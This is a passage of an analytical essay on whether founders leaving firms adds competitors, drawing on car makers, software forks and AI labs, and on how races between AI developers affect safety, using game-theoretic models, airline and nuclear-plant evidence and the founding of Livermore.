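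However, a breakaway firm that survives for a few years may not add a lasting competitor. Klepper counted 272 car makers in 1909 and nine in 1941, although production had grown enormously. Chandler's company, which had outlived Lozier, sold itself in 1929 to Hupp, whose founder had earlier left Ford. By the 1940s the industry had room for so few firms that the earlier breakaways had mostly changed which firms competed rather than how many. That change was still large, since breakaways made most of the leading cars by the 1910s.

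A breakaway was less likely to push out another company in the semiconductor industry, where the number of companies making integrated circuits rose from 154 in 1973 to 210 in 1987. Breakaways made up nearly all of the larger producers in Silicon Valley.

*Scaling Production*, a later paper on Detroit, criticises Klepper's explanation for relying mainly on firm survival. The same criticism applies to net entry, since a company that survives by selling a few hundred cars a year counts as much as Ford.

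### Forks

Software developers leave better records of their splits than car makers did, because the code and its history are usually public. Anyone who dislikes how a project is going can copy the code and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. In *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, Robles and González-Barahona (2012) searched the English Wikipedia for every fork it mentioned. They kept 220 of the 235 candidates they found, discarding, for example, projects that had only changed their name. To count as a fork, a project needed a new name, its own copy of the code, its own website and mailing lists, and a separate group of developers.

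Technical reasons were the most common, accounting for 60 forks (27%), usually because the maintainers had refused to add a feature. Another 44 (20%) began when somebody took over a project because its developers had stopped work or seemed likely to. Developers who wanted the community to have more say started 29, legal issues such as licences led to 24, and companies pursuing a commercial strategy created 20. Only 16 came mainly from fundamental disagreements among the developers. The categories overlap, though. One group forked the messaging program Pidgin because its developers would not let users resize a text box by hand, but there was a deeper dispute behind that complaint.

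Robles and González-Barahona then checked which projects were still active.

| What happened | Forks | Share | Active projects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continued | 95 | 43.6% | Two |
| The original ended, and people had forked it because of that | 44 | about 20% | One |
| The original ended for other reasons | 21 | about 10% | One |
| The fork ended | 30 | 13.8% | One |
| Both ended | 19 | 8.7% | None |
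| The two merged | 7 | 3.2% | One |
| Other | 2 | 0.9% | |

These figures allow a rough estimate of net entry. Excluding the 44 takeovers and the two unclassified cases, people forked 172 projects that were still going, and 248 of the originals and forks were active at the end. If all the originals would have survived without the split, the forks added 76 projects, a net entry of 0.44 per fork. If the 40 originals that ended would have ended anyway, net entry was 116, or 0.67 per fork. Both estimates are too high if some of the people who forked a project would otherwise have written a similar program from scratch.

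The sample also favours forks that did well enough for somebody to mention them on Wikipedia. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, avoided this problem by searching GitHub, the site where most open-source developers now keep their code. GitHub lists 47 million forks, but many are short-lived copies that a developer makes to propose a change to the original, or passive mirrors of it (*Mind the Gap*, 2026). Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote a program that looked for signs of independent development, such as a new name, contributions from outsiders or more than a year of separate work. It found 15,306 independent forks, about one in 3,000.

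In 47.6% of these cases the fork outlived an original that had been active when the fork began, and in 43.6% the fork itself died out. Zhou and colleagues report that both stayed active in 8.8%, but this includes 576 forks that revived a dead project whose original stayed dead. Without them the share is about 5%. The difference from the 44% on Wikipedia probably comes from the samples more than from any change in how forks fare, since the GitHub search included tiny projects that only three users had starred. AI companies that make the news are more like the Wikipedia sample, including its bias towards successful splits.

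Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 18 developers and found that the old stigma against forking had largely disappeared. More than half had copied the code to contribute to the original project, and developed it separately only after the maintainers ignored or rejected their changes. Many described their forks as complements to the original, for users it did not serve. If so, even counting only the cases where both projects survive overstates the number of new competitors. But only four of the 18 had maintained an original project, and the others had some reason to describe their own forks as harmless.

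A fork's effect on its parent project depends on who leaves. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) examines three popular projects whose owners replaced an open-source licence with a more restrictive one, and the forks that followed.

Redis, a database, was hurt the most. In the year before the change, 12 regular contributors from other companies made 54% of its commits, the changes that developers save to a project's code. In the six months afterwards, it had no regular outside contributors. Of the 29 regular contributors to the fork, Valkey, 18 had previously worked on Redis. The company's own staff made commits faster, but on Foster's figures the overall rate still fell by about 30%.

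Terraform, which companies use to manage cloud computing, lost almost no developers to its fork, OpenTofu. Employees of Terraform's owner had written nearly all the code, and none of OpenTofu's 31 regular contributors had ever worked on the original. The owner's regular contributors made 1,620 commits in the year after the license change, up from 971. Elasticsearch, a search program, was also developed almost entirely in-house, and Amazon started its fork largely with Amazon staff. So OpenTofu's developers were almost all an addition to the field, while Valkey took much of its workforce from Redis.

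Even Valkey brought in new people. Redis had 18 regular contributors before the split, and six months afterwards the two projects together had 36. The excitement of a new fork may explain some of that increase. A parent project can also recover after a split, and RedMonk's *valkey at two* (2026) notes that the original author of Redis has since returned to the project.

Settling the original grievance may not reunite the projects either. In August 2024 the owner of Elasticsearch restored an open-source licence, the main thing the fork's supporters had wanted. The following month Amazon transferred the fork to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, where it continued as a separate project. Very few of the forks in the 2012 study merged back, and when they did, the developers usually dropped one version because combining the code was too difficult.

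### Companies founded by people who left AI developers

Since 2021, people have left AI companies to start new ones often enough that journalists treat it as a trend. Kanetkar (2024), in *AI labs are fragmenting because of ego clashes and commercial pressures*, traced the trend to Anthropic. In November 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* listed several other companies run by former OpenAI staff.

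The sums raised grew in 2026. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) describes a company whose chief executive once co-led a Google DeepMind team. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised more than that in one round for Discovery Loop, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news page that relays the *Financial Times* report. Two former OpenAI employees, Kevin Weil (Sunil, 2026, *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation*) and the researcher Miles Wang (Dina, 2026, *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*), were also seeking money that summer.

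In the table, a frontier model means a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time.

| Company | Founders had worked at | Stated aim or reason | Funding | Trains frontier models | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI | Safety, and leaders whom the founders trusted | $124 million in 2021; $15 billion more announced in November 2025 | Yes | Late 2026: among the leading developers |
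| Character.AI (2021) | Google | Chatbots for the public | $150 million in 2023 | No | August 2024: founders back at Google |
| Inflection AI (2022) | Google DeepMind | A personal assistant | $1.3 billion in 2023 | Until 2024 | March 2024: Microsoft hired most of its staff |
| xAI (2023) | OpenAI (Elon Musk) | To understand the universe | $6 billion in May 2024 | Yes | Late 2026: part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company |
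| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | OpenAI | To build a safe AI far more capable than people, free of commercial pressure | More than $1 billion | None released by November 2025 | November 2025: no product |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | OpenAI | AI that people can understand and adapt | $2 billion in 2025 | None released by November 2025 | January 2026: two founders back at OpenAI |
| Periodic Labs (2025) | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | AI for science | $300 million in 2025 | No | November 2025: operating |
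| Mirendil (2026) | Google DeepMind | Frontier AI research | $1.2 billion in two rounds | Unclear | November 2026: second round announced |
| Miles Wang's company (2026) | OpenAI | Drug discovery | In talks for $200 million | No | July 2026: no name or product |
| Kevin Weil's company (2026) | OpenAI | AI for science | Seeking a valuation of at least $750 million | Unclear | August 2026: raising money |
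| Discovery Loop (2026) | Google | Faster scientific progress | $1.2 billion | Unclear | December 2026: 43 staff hired |

Of these 11 companies, only Anthropic and xAI have clearly become lasting rivals to OpenAI and Google in general-purpose models. Four of the others work on science or medicine. They may still compete for researchers and computers with the laboratories their founders left, but a drug company that uses AI could also become a customer of its founder's former laboratory.

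Anthropic's split from OpenAI is the best example of a split that added a developer. Both companies still train leading models, so the net gain is close to one developer unless Anthropic's founders would have started a company anyway.

xAI is harder to attribute to a split. Musk founded it five years after leaving OpenAI's board, when ChatGPT had already shown how valuable language models could be. The quarrel was evidently not enough by itself to produce xAI, though it may have been necessary, since Musk would have had little reason to compete with a company he controlled.

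A split can be partly reversed when founders return to the company they left. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, and he co-founded Character.AI. Google hired him back three years later, and Character.AI carried on without him. Similarly, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two of the founders of Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Neither case changed the number of companies, but both startups became weaker competitors.

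Only Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence make safety central to their stated purpose. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after taking part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. Axios attributes both that attempt and Anthropic's founding to disagreements over safety, but accounts of Anthropic's origins conflict and don't support so simple an explanation. Most of the 2026 companies advertise a scientific goal and do not mention a dispute. Google is an investor in Mirendil, which is hard to reconcile with a bitter departure.

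### Whether money matters more than the quarrel

Some investors think that splits now result as much from available money as from disagreement. In a study reported by Kanetkar, the investment firm Air Street Capital attributed the fragmentation of AI laboratories to scientific disagreement, commercial pressure, personality clashes and the availability of capital. Investors put $22.9 billion into developers of general-purpose models in roughly the first ten months of 2024, more than in all of 2023. Noel Hurley, who runs a small AI company, told Kanetkar that investors look for superstars and inflate their reputations because this helps them sell their stakes.

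The disagreement model allows for this, since people with access to cheap funding will leave over smaller disagreements. The car industry offers some support. Klepper found that firms around Detroit produced breakaways at nearly three times the rate of comparable firms elsewhere. This was probably because it was easier to start a car company near suppliers, skilled workers and investors, rather than because Detroit's managers disagreed that much more often, although Klepper also considered other explanations.

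Investor demand may also reduce the number of developers that a split adds. If an investor is determined to own part of an AI company and would otherwise have backed another one, the split affects only who gets the money. Investors can find AI companies that didn't come from a split, such as Noeri, which Stanford professors started to build AI that improves itself. It raised $110 million in November 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*.

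But investors may be paying for particular people. Wang's company had a proposed valuation of $2 billion before it had a name or product, so there was little else to pay for. Founders who had left leading car makers also started with far more capital than other newcomers, and their companies lasted longer. When experienced people are scarcer than money, their departure creates a competitor that investors could not have created by backing someone else.

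The timing of the AI companies fits a mix of the two explanations. Anthropic's founders left well before the investment boom that followed ChatGPT, so their departure is hard to explain by easy funding. The 2026 companies appeared when founders could raise $1 billion within months, and several might not have existed if funding had been scarcer. Well-funded companies can still lose founders to disagreements. The French company H, whose founders included former DeepMind staff, raised $220 million in May 2024, and three of its founders left within months over what they called operational differences.

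### What computing costs do to the count

Many well-funded breakaways may never rival the largest developers because computing is so expensive. Axios reported in late 2025 that training a frontier model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and might soon cost close to $1 billion. At that price, Discovery Loop's entire first round would pay for roughly one such model, leaving little for staff or the computers needed to serve customers. Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital told Kanetkar that he could not see how a company could compete by raising $100 million when its rivals were securing their own data centres.

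Even much larger sums can be too little. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and trained its own large models, but less than a year later most of its staff were working for Microsoft. Anthropic got past this barrier with investment from Google and Amazon, and in November 2025 from Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing backer, and the chip maker Nvidia. Anthropic counts as an additional developer, but it depends on companies that sell competing models.

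Hurley expected a "yo-yo effect", in which two or three large companies would absorb the new laboratories that did not specialise. Car makers consolidated in the same way, but it took three decades. AI had not consolidated this way by late 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX were still developing their own general-purpose models, as were several Chinese companies.

Computing costs may also become less of an obstacle. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded in late 2025, is trying to train AI with much less data and computing power. It raised $1 billion in October 2026, by which time its valuation had quadrupled since January to $6 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). If its methods work and others can copy them, a group with modest funding that leaves a large laboratory could become a serious rival, and future splits would add more developers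 than the record since 2021 suggests.

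## The argument that more rivals take less care

When a split does add a competitor, many people expect the whole field to become less careful. Their argument has five premises:

1. The split adds a team that can build the same technology, or brings a rival closer to the leader.
2. The team that finishes first gains much more than the others.
3. A team can finish sooner by spending less on safety.
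4. A serious accident would hurt everyone, including teams that took every precaution.
5. When a rival gets closer, each team therefore gives up some safety to stay ahead, and expects the rival to do the same.

If all five premises are true, a split makes disaster more likely. In the histories of car makers and software projects, the first is often false because many breakaways replace their parents or die out. The rest of the argument depends on how large the prize is, who pays for accidents, and whether rivals can see what the others are doing.

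### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument into a mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

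Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake. Safety cannot exceed 1, so a leader whose lead is larger than the enmity takes every precaution.

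With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but that would be worth 0.2, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). At an enmity of 1, the second team gets nothing from the leader's success and will take almost any risk to prevent it. The leader's safety then falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

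The model is useful for working out which changes make a race more dangerous, but these percentages are not forecasts. Nobody can measure a real laboratory's lead on the model's scale, where 1 is the whole advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

### What a split does to the leader's safety

Suppose a laboratory has a capability of 0.9, its nearest rival has 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.4, so the laboratory's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. Then a group of its researchers leaves. The laboratory's capability falls to 0.8, and their new laboratory starts at 0.6. The lead is now 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. If the quarrel also raises enmity to 1, the chance rises to 80%.

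In this calculation, the second team's enmity limits how safe the leader can be. A parent organization with no grudge against its breakaway group still has to cut corners if that group would do almost anything to stop the parent from winning.

Enmity in this sense does not require anger. Founders who leave because they think their old laboratory will cause a catastrophe or use its power badly have a reason to fear its success, even if they remain friends with everyone there. Ilya Sutskever objected to Elon Musk's bid for control of OpenAI for this kind of reason. A mission dispute could therefore raise enmity more than a quarrel over money, which a payment can settle.

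A split can also make the race safer in the model. If the group leaves the second laboratory instead, and that laboratory's capability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the leader's advantage grows to 0.5 and the leader can take every precaution. Splits make the race more dangerous when they happen at the front of the field, like the one that produced Anthropic, or when the breakaway group quickly reaches the front.

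### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his colleagues also calculated the average risk before anyone knows which team will be ahead. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill matters much more than risk-taking. At a *μ* of 5, the best possible team leads the worst by five times what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

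The table gives the chance of disaster according to their formulas, at an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When risk-taking matters as much as skill, going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely, whatever the teams know. If they know everybody's capability, this happens because the gap between the best two teams shrinks. With *n* teams, the average gap is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range of capability for two teams and a sixth for five.

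Adding teams lowers the risk when skill matters most and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. But at this enmity, this happens only when *μ* is above about 3.8, by which point the risk has already fallen to about 5%. The model therefore gives little reason to expect that adding teams would make a dangerous race safer.

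More information generally increases the danger. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because nobody can see that a small cut in safety would be enough to win. Two teams that know both capabilities are safer than two that know only their own when *μ* is 1, but more dangerous when *μ* is 5.

Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that persuading teams to merge would usually help. Dividing a team would be useful only in "very specific situations", and only if the divided teams did not recall each other's capabilities. Founders who have just left a laboratory know what it can do, who is good at what and which projects are failing. Their knowledge goes out of date, but for the first year or two a founder split is close to the opposite of the case in which the model shows a benefit from dividing a team.

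### How one mistaken judgement can be enough

The race model assumes that teams knowingly take risks to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that extra teams can be dangerous even if every team cares only about the common good.

Suppose several groups can each take a step, such as releasing a new organism, that could do harm even if only one of them takes it. Each group independently estimates the step's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic group decides whether the step is taken. If the step is harmful, and each group has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one of *N* groups takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

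A single group with a 5% chance of error takes the harmful step 5% of the time. If it splits into two groups that judge independently, the chance that at least one takes the step is almost 10%. With five independent groups, it is about 23%. Bostrom and his colleagues gave an example in which each group was wrong about 16% of the time, and four groups were enough to raise the chance to about half. One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

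A split matters here because it removes the need to persuade anyone. If five groups work inside one organisation that takes a step only when a majority approves, the same 5% error rates give about a 0.1% chance of taking it wrongly. Few organisations vote like that, but many let a worried colleague delay a decision. After a split, neither side can delay the other's decisions.

However, former colleagues do not judge independently. They have read the same results, trained under the same people and often share the same blind spots. If they always made the same mistakes, five groups would be no more dangerous than one. If half of each group's 5% risk came from a belief they all share and the other half from its own errors, the chance that at least one of the five takes the harmful step would be about 14%. The formula, which assumes independent groups, therefore exaggerates the risk a split adds,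 at least while the two sides still think alike. It may be more accurate when the split is over how dangerous the technology is, because those groups disagree from the start.

The effect of one more rival also depends on how many groups could already take the step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to AI, with the least cautious developer determining the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Most of those programmes were far behind the leaders, and with only two or three capable developers, one more makes a real difference. If all 72 had been able to take a dangerous step, and each had an independent 5% chance of misjudging it, at least one would almost certainly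 have taken it, and one more group would barely have mattered.

Groups can reduce the curse if they know about it. A group that finds itself more optimistic than everybody else can treat that as evidence of its own error, just as experienced auction bidders bid less because the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Under the assumptions Bostrom and his colleagues chose, each of four groups should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as its typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* goes further, arguing that agents who know they are fallible largely avoid the problem. Founders who have just left because they trusted their own judgement over their colleagues' are likely to find it hard to doubt that judgement.

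*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without general approval has often turned out well, and quotes Bostrom and his colleagues conceding that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. The concession is important for technologies whose mistakes people can correct, because refusing to let anyone experiment with them would do more harm than a few failures, but it is less reassuring when nobody can undo the mistakes.

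### Whether there is one decisive prize

Both the race model and the curse leave out most of what happens in an ordinary market. The race model has one winner, and the second team gets nothing from its own work. In the car industry, Ford's success did not stop other companies from selling cars. AI has not had a single winner so far either. Anthropic started years after OpenAI and became one of the leading developers.

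People who worry about AI races reply that a later stage could be different, because a developer whose AI could do its research might pull away from everyone else. How close the prize is also matters. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers who can skip safety procedures to move faster, at a risk to themselves, and treats a prize that can be won in a few rounds of work separately from a distant one.

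A race can happen without a decisive prize if moving first brings a lasting advantage. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied two firms that can release an AI system at once or test it for a period first. Releasing at once wins a larger market share and reveals whether the system is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws it, but by then it may have done great harm, and the firm pays for only part of that harm.

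Two competing firms may each release a technology too early for fear of losing the market, even though both would earn more by waiting. They may also make the opposite mistake, each holding back to let the other find out whether the technology works, so that fewer firms release it than would maximize their joint profits. As the chance that the system is unsafe rises from low to high, with other conditions unchanged, the firms go from releasing too early, to holding back too much, to both waiting because the risk is obviously too great.

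Founder splits probably make early release more likely in this model. Two firms are more likely to race the more alike their systems are, because a firm gains most from being early when its rival's system is probably safe too. Breakaways tend to copy a good deal from the parent firm, so their systems may well share its strengths and faults. If testing is poor, though, this similarity gives each firm a stronger reason to let the other release first.

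### Customers, liability and the cost of an accident

A firm that causes an accident may lose customers and have to pay damages. If these costs are high enough, a careful firm can beat a careless one, and premise 3 fails because cutting safety no longer helps a team win.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on another company's AI system and compete partly on safety. These firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants to outdo the others. But competition also lowers their profits, which leaves them less to invest. A split that adds competitors could therefore raise or lower spending on safety.

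Competing on safety works best when customers bear the harm and can see who caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on people other than the customers, such as the victims of fake intimate images, and that companies have little reason to prevent harms that are delayed or hard to trace. A company that holds back a model for more testing also risks losing customers to less cautious rivals.

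Liability helps to the extent that it makes the firm pay. Choi and his colleagues found that the choice of a single firm with no competitors matches society's interest if the harm to others, divided by the harm the firm pays for, equals the benefit to customers divided by the firm's profit. Suppose the firm earns 10 from a product and customers gain 40, so that benefit divided by profit is 4. A firm that would pay 20 after an accident then chooses well if the accident would do 80 of harm to others. If the harm would be 800, the firm releases the product too readily. Liability does the least about the accidents people fear most, because no firm can pay for a large enough catastrophe.

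### Racing while expecting to lose by it

Some companies keep building a technology that they warn could kill everyone. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, offer an explanation that allows the warnings to be sincere. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread across more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

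When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to do the firm more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster caused by a rival, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's summary of the result: "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes".

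But breakaways can also add to a field's total resources. Many of the recent AI companies raised billions of dollars from new investors. In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. With few firms, it also lowers the risk, because each can spend more on safety as well as speed. With many firms, it raises the risk. A well-funded breakaway is therefore least worrying in a field with very few developers, although it adds another developer to that field.

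A firm that can convince its rivals that it will go slowly gives them a reason to slow down too, because they have less to fear from it. This differs from the race to the top, in which rivals copy a careful competitor's practices.

### Whether rivals can agree to slow down

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing need not be in anyone's interest, because racing makes opponents more likely to race and people may overestimate what the winner would gain. It rejects the usual argument for racing, which treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In that argument, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back.

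Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when rivals who care only about profit would stop developing a technology. The first, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models two firms that keep developing until each decides to stop for good. If each firm can see at once when its rival stops, there is a limit to how far they go. At that limit, a firm that stops knows its rival will stop too, because continuing alone is no longer worth the risk.

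If news of a stop travels slowly, the limit can disappear. A firm that stops first falls behind a rival that doesn't yet know it has stopped, so both may keep going until disaster. The same happens if each firm thinks the other is probably a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low enough, every possible outcome of the model ends in disaster.

Information therefore helps here, while in the 2013 model it usually hurt. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, teams know one another's strength before they make their one decision, and they use that knowledge to calculate how much safety they can give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know what a rival is doing while they can still respond. After a split, the two sides know a lot about each other's strength but can no longer watch each other's decisions, and they may also trust each other less. Under both models, that combination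 is bad for safety.

In the second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger begins only when the most advanced firm gets ahead of that research. Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow 20% a year, while keeping pace with safety research would make them grow 10%. If getting ahead brings a constant risk of disaster, the firms do better to keep pace once that risk is above about 10% a year.

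Above a certain level of risk, racing is no longer stable and firms restrain themselves without government intervention. Below a second, lower level, racing is the only stable outcome, and in between both are possible. Restraint is harder when firms keep their newest systems secret, because a rival can build a lead before anyone notices. The threshold in the example is a 10% yearly chance of a catastrophe, which few people would accept. It is that high because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and they would slow down at a lower risk if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

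Rivals from the OpenAI splits have shown some interest in restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who were on other sides of those splits, voiced support. This is evidence against the idea that the quarrels made cooperation impossible, but it is weak, because supporting a slowdown requires no sacrifice until somebody slows down. In January Amodei had said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

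### Evidence from people, airlines and nuclear plants

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether competition makes real people careless, which models alone cannot show. It paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money immediately, but raised a participant's own risk of losing, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not just a taste for risk, helped to explain unsafe choices. A breakaway usually starts behind its parent, so the result is a reason to watch breakaways closely. But the participants risked only their own payoffs and had one rival each, so the experiment does not show how people act when an accident would hurt everyone, or when a third competitor arrives.

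Airlines offer a much longer record, with real accidents. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She used each airline's profit margin in one year to predict its accidents in the next. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For an airline with the average rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

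The basic estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. But the link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it is unlikely to exist simply because good managers were good at both profits and safety. The effect seemed strongest in the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect in the largest. The regulator may have watched large airlines more closely, or they may have been able to borrow more easily when money was short.

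Rose's finding supports a part of the argument missing from the race model, that a company short of money may cut back on safety even if it is not racing anyone. But the finding does not show that competition itself caused accidents. After the United States removed most economic controls on airlines in 1978, new airlines entered, and Rose found no rise in accident risk.

In a later study, Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, which announced the results, he found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. They were least safe when they were close to their financial target, perhaps because managers who could just reach it had the most reason to cut spending. If the same is true of AI companies, a close race for a deadline or a funding round may be riskier than falling far behind.

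American nuclear power plants offer a more direct test of competition, because only some of them were exposed to it. Around 2000, about half of the country's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity in a competitive market. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at these plants with the change at plants that stayed under price controls, and found that safety had improved after the sales, though many people had expected the new owners to cut corners.

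In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reported fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and lower radiation doses for workers. Electricity output rose by 10 percentage points over the same period. Hausman argued that a running plant made a great deal of money in a competitive market, so a safety problem that shut it down was very expensive. A utility with guaranteed prices lost less money from a shutdown.

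Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. Neither the original analysis nor Lei and Tsai's found that competition had made the plants less safe.

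Nuclear plants lack two of the things that make a race dangerous. No owner could win a decisive prize by finishing first, and an owner who skipped maintenance risked losing its own income. Hausman also thought that the result depended on a strong regulator that could close an unsafe plant, and warned that counts of small events may be a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. Where developers of a new technology have no such regulator, and a careless release does them little harm, the plants' record gives little reassurance.

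Hausman made an exception for plants close to shutting down. An owner who expects no future profits has less reason to pay for repairs. An organisation that lost its best people in a split could be in the same position, as could a breakaway about to run out of money.

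## Rival laboratories as a check: Los Alamos and Livermore

A second group can also make a technology safer, because it may notice mistakes that the first group no longer sees in its own work. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor illustrated this with car brakes, in an example that appears in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. If each brake circuit has a 10% chance of failing, and the circuits are independent, two fail together only 1% of the time, and three only 0.1%.

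This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which each extra group that can take a harmful step alone adds danger. An extra group reduces danger when any one group can catch a mistake in time. A founder split usually has both effects, because it creates another organisation that can act and another set of experts who are free to criticise. The critics help only if they can see the other side's work and if somebody with the power to stop it listens to them.

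The United States has tried this idea the longest. Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design its nuclear weapons from 1952 until the country stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

### How Livermore began

Scientists at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. One of them, Edward Teller, wanted to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb next, and pressed harder for it after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, was much more cautious about the hydrogen bomb. He now chaired the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. President Truman decided in favour of the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. Teller still thought that Los Alamos, under its new director, Norris Bradbury, was not committed to the work. He moved to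 the University of Chicago and campaigned for a second laboratory.

This was an unusual mission dispute because the dissenter objected to too much caution. According to an article in Washington Monthly, scientists at Los Alamos afterwards thought the new laboratory was radical and potentially dangerous, while scientists at Livermore thought Los Alamos was stodgy and afraid of risk.

*Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) gives Ernest Lawrence, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, a larger part in Livermore's founding than the usual story does. In that story, which Hacker called "partisan, highly colored, and incomplete", Teller and his Air Force allies defeated Oppenheimer and a complacent AEC in a little over a year. In 1950 Lawrence had obtained a disused naval air station at Livermore,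 40 miles from Berkeley, for a giant particle accelerator meant to manufacture nuclear materials. The accelerator never ran without trouble, and the AEC cancelled the programme in August 1952. But it left Lawrence with a suitable site, and a team of young Berkeley physicists had meanwhile impressed the AEC by measuring one of the 1951 nuclear tests.

In December 1951 Thomas Murray, one of the five AEC commissioners, asked Lawrence about starting a second laboratory. Lawrence sent Herbert York, a former student who had helped lead the measurement team, to find out what Teller and others wanted. In February 1952 Lawrence showed Teller around Livermore. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, had both opposed a second laboratory. They later testified that the combination of Lawrence, a ready site and a group of experienced young physicists had helped change their minds.

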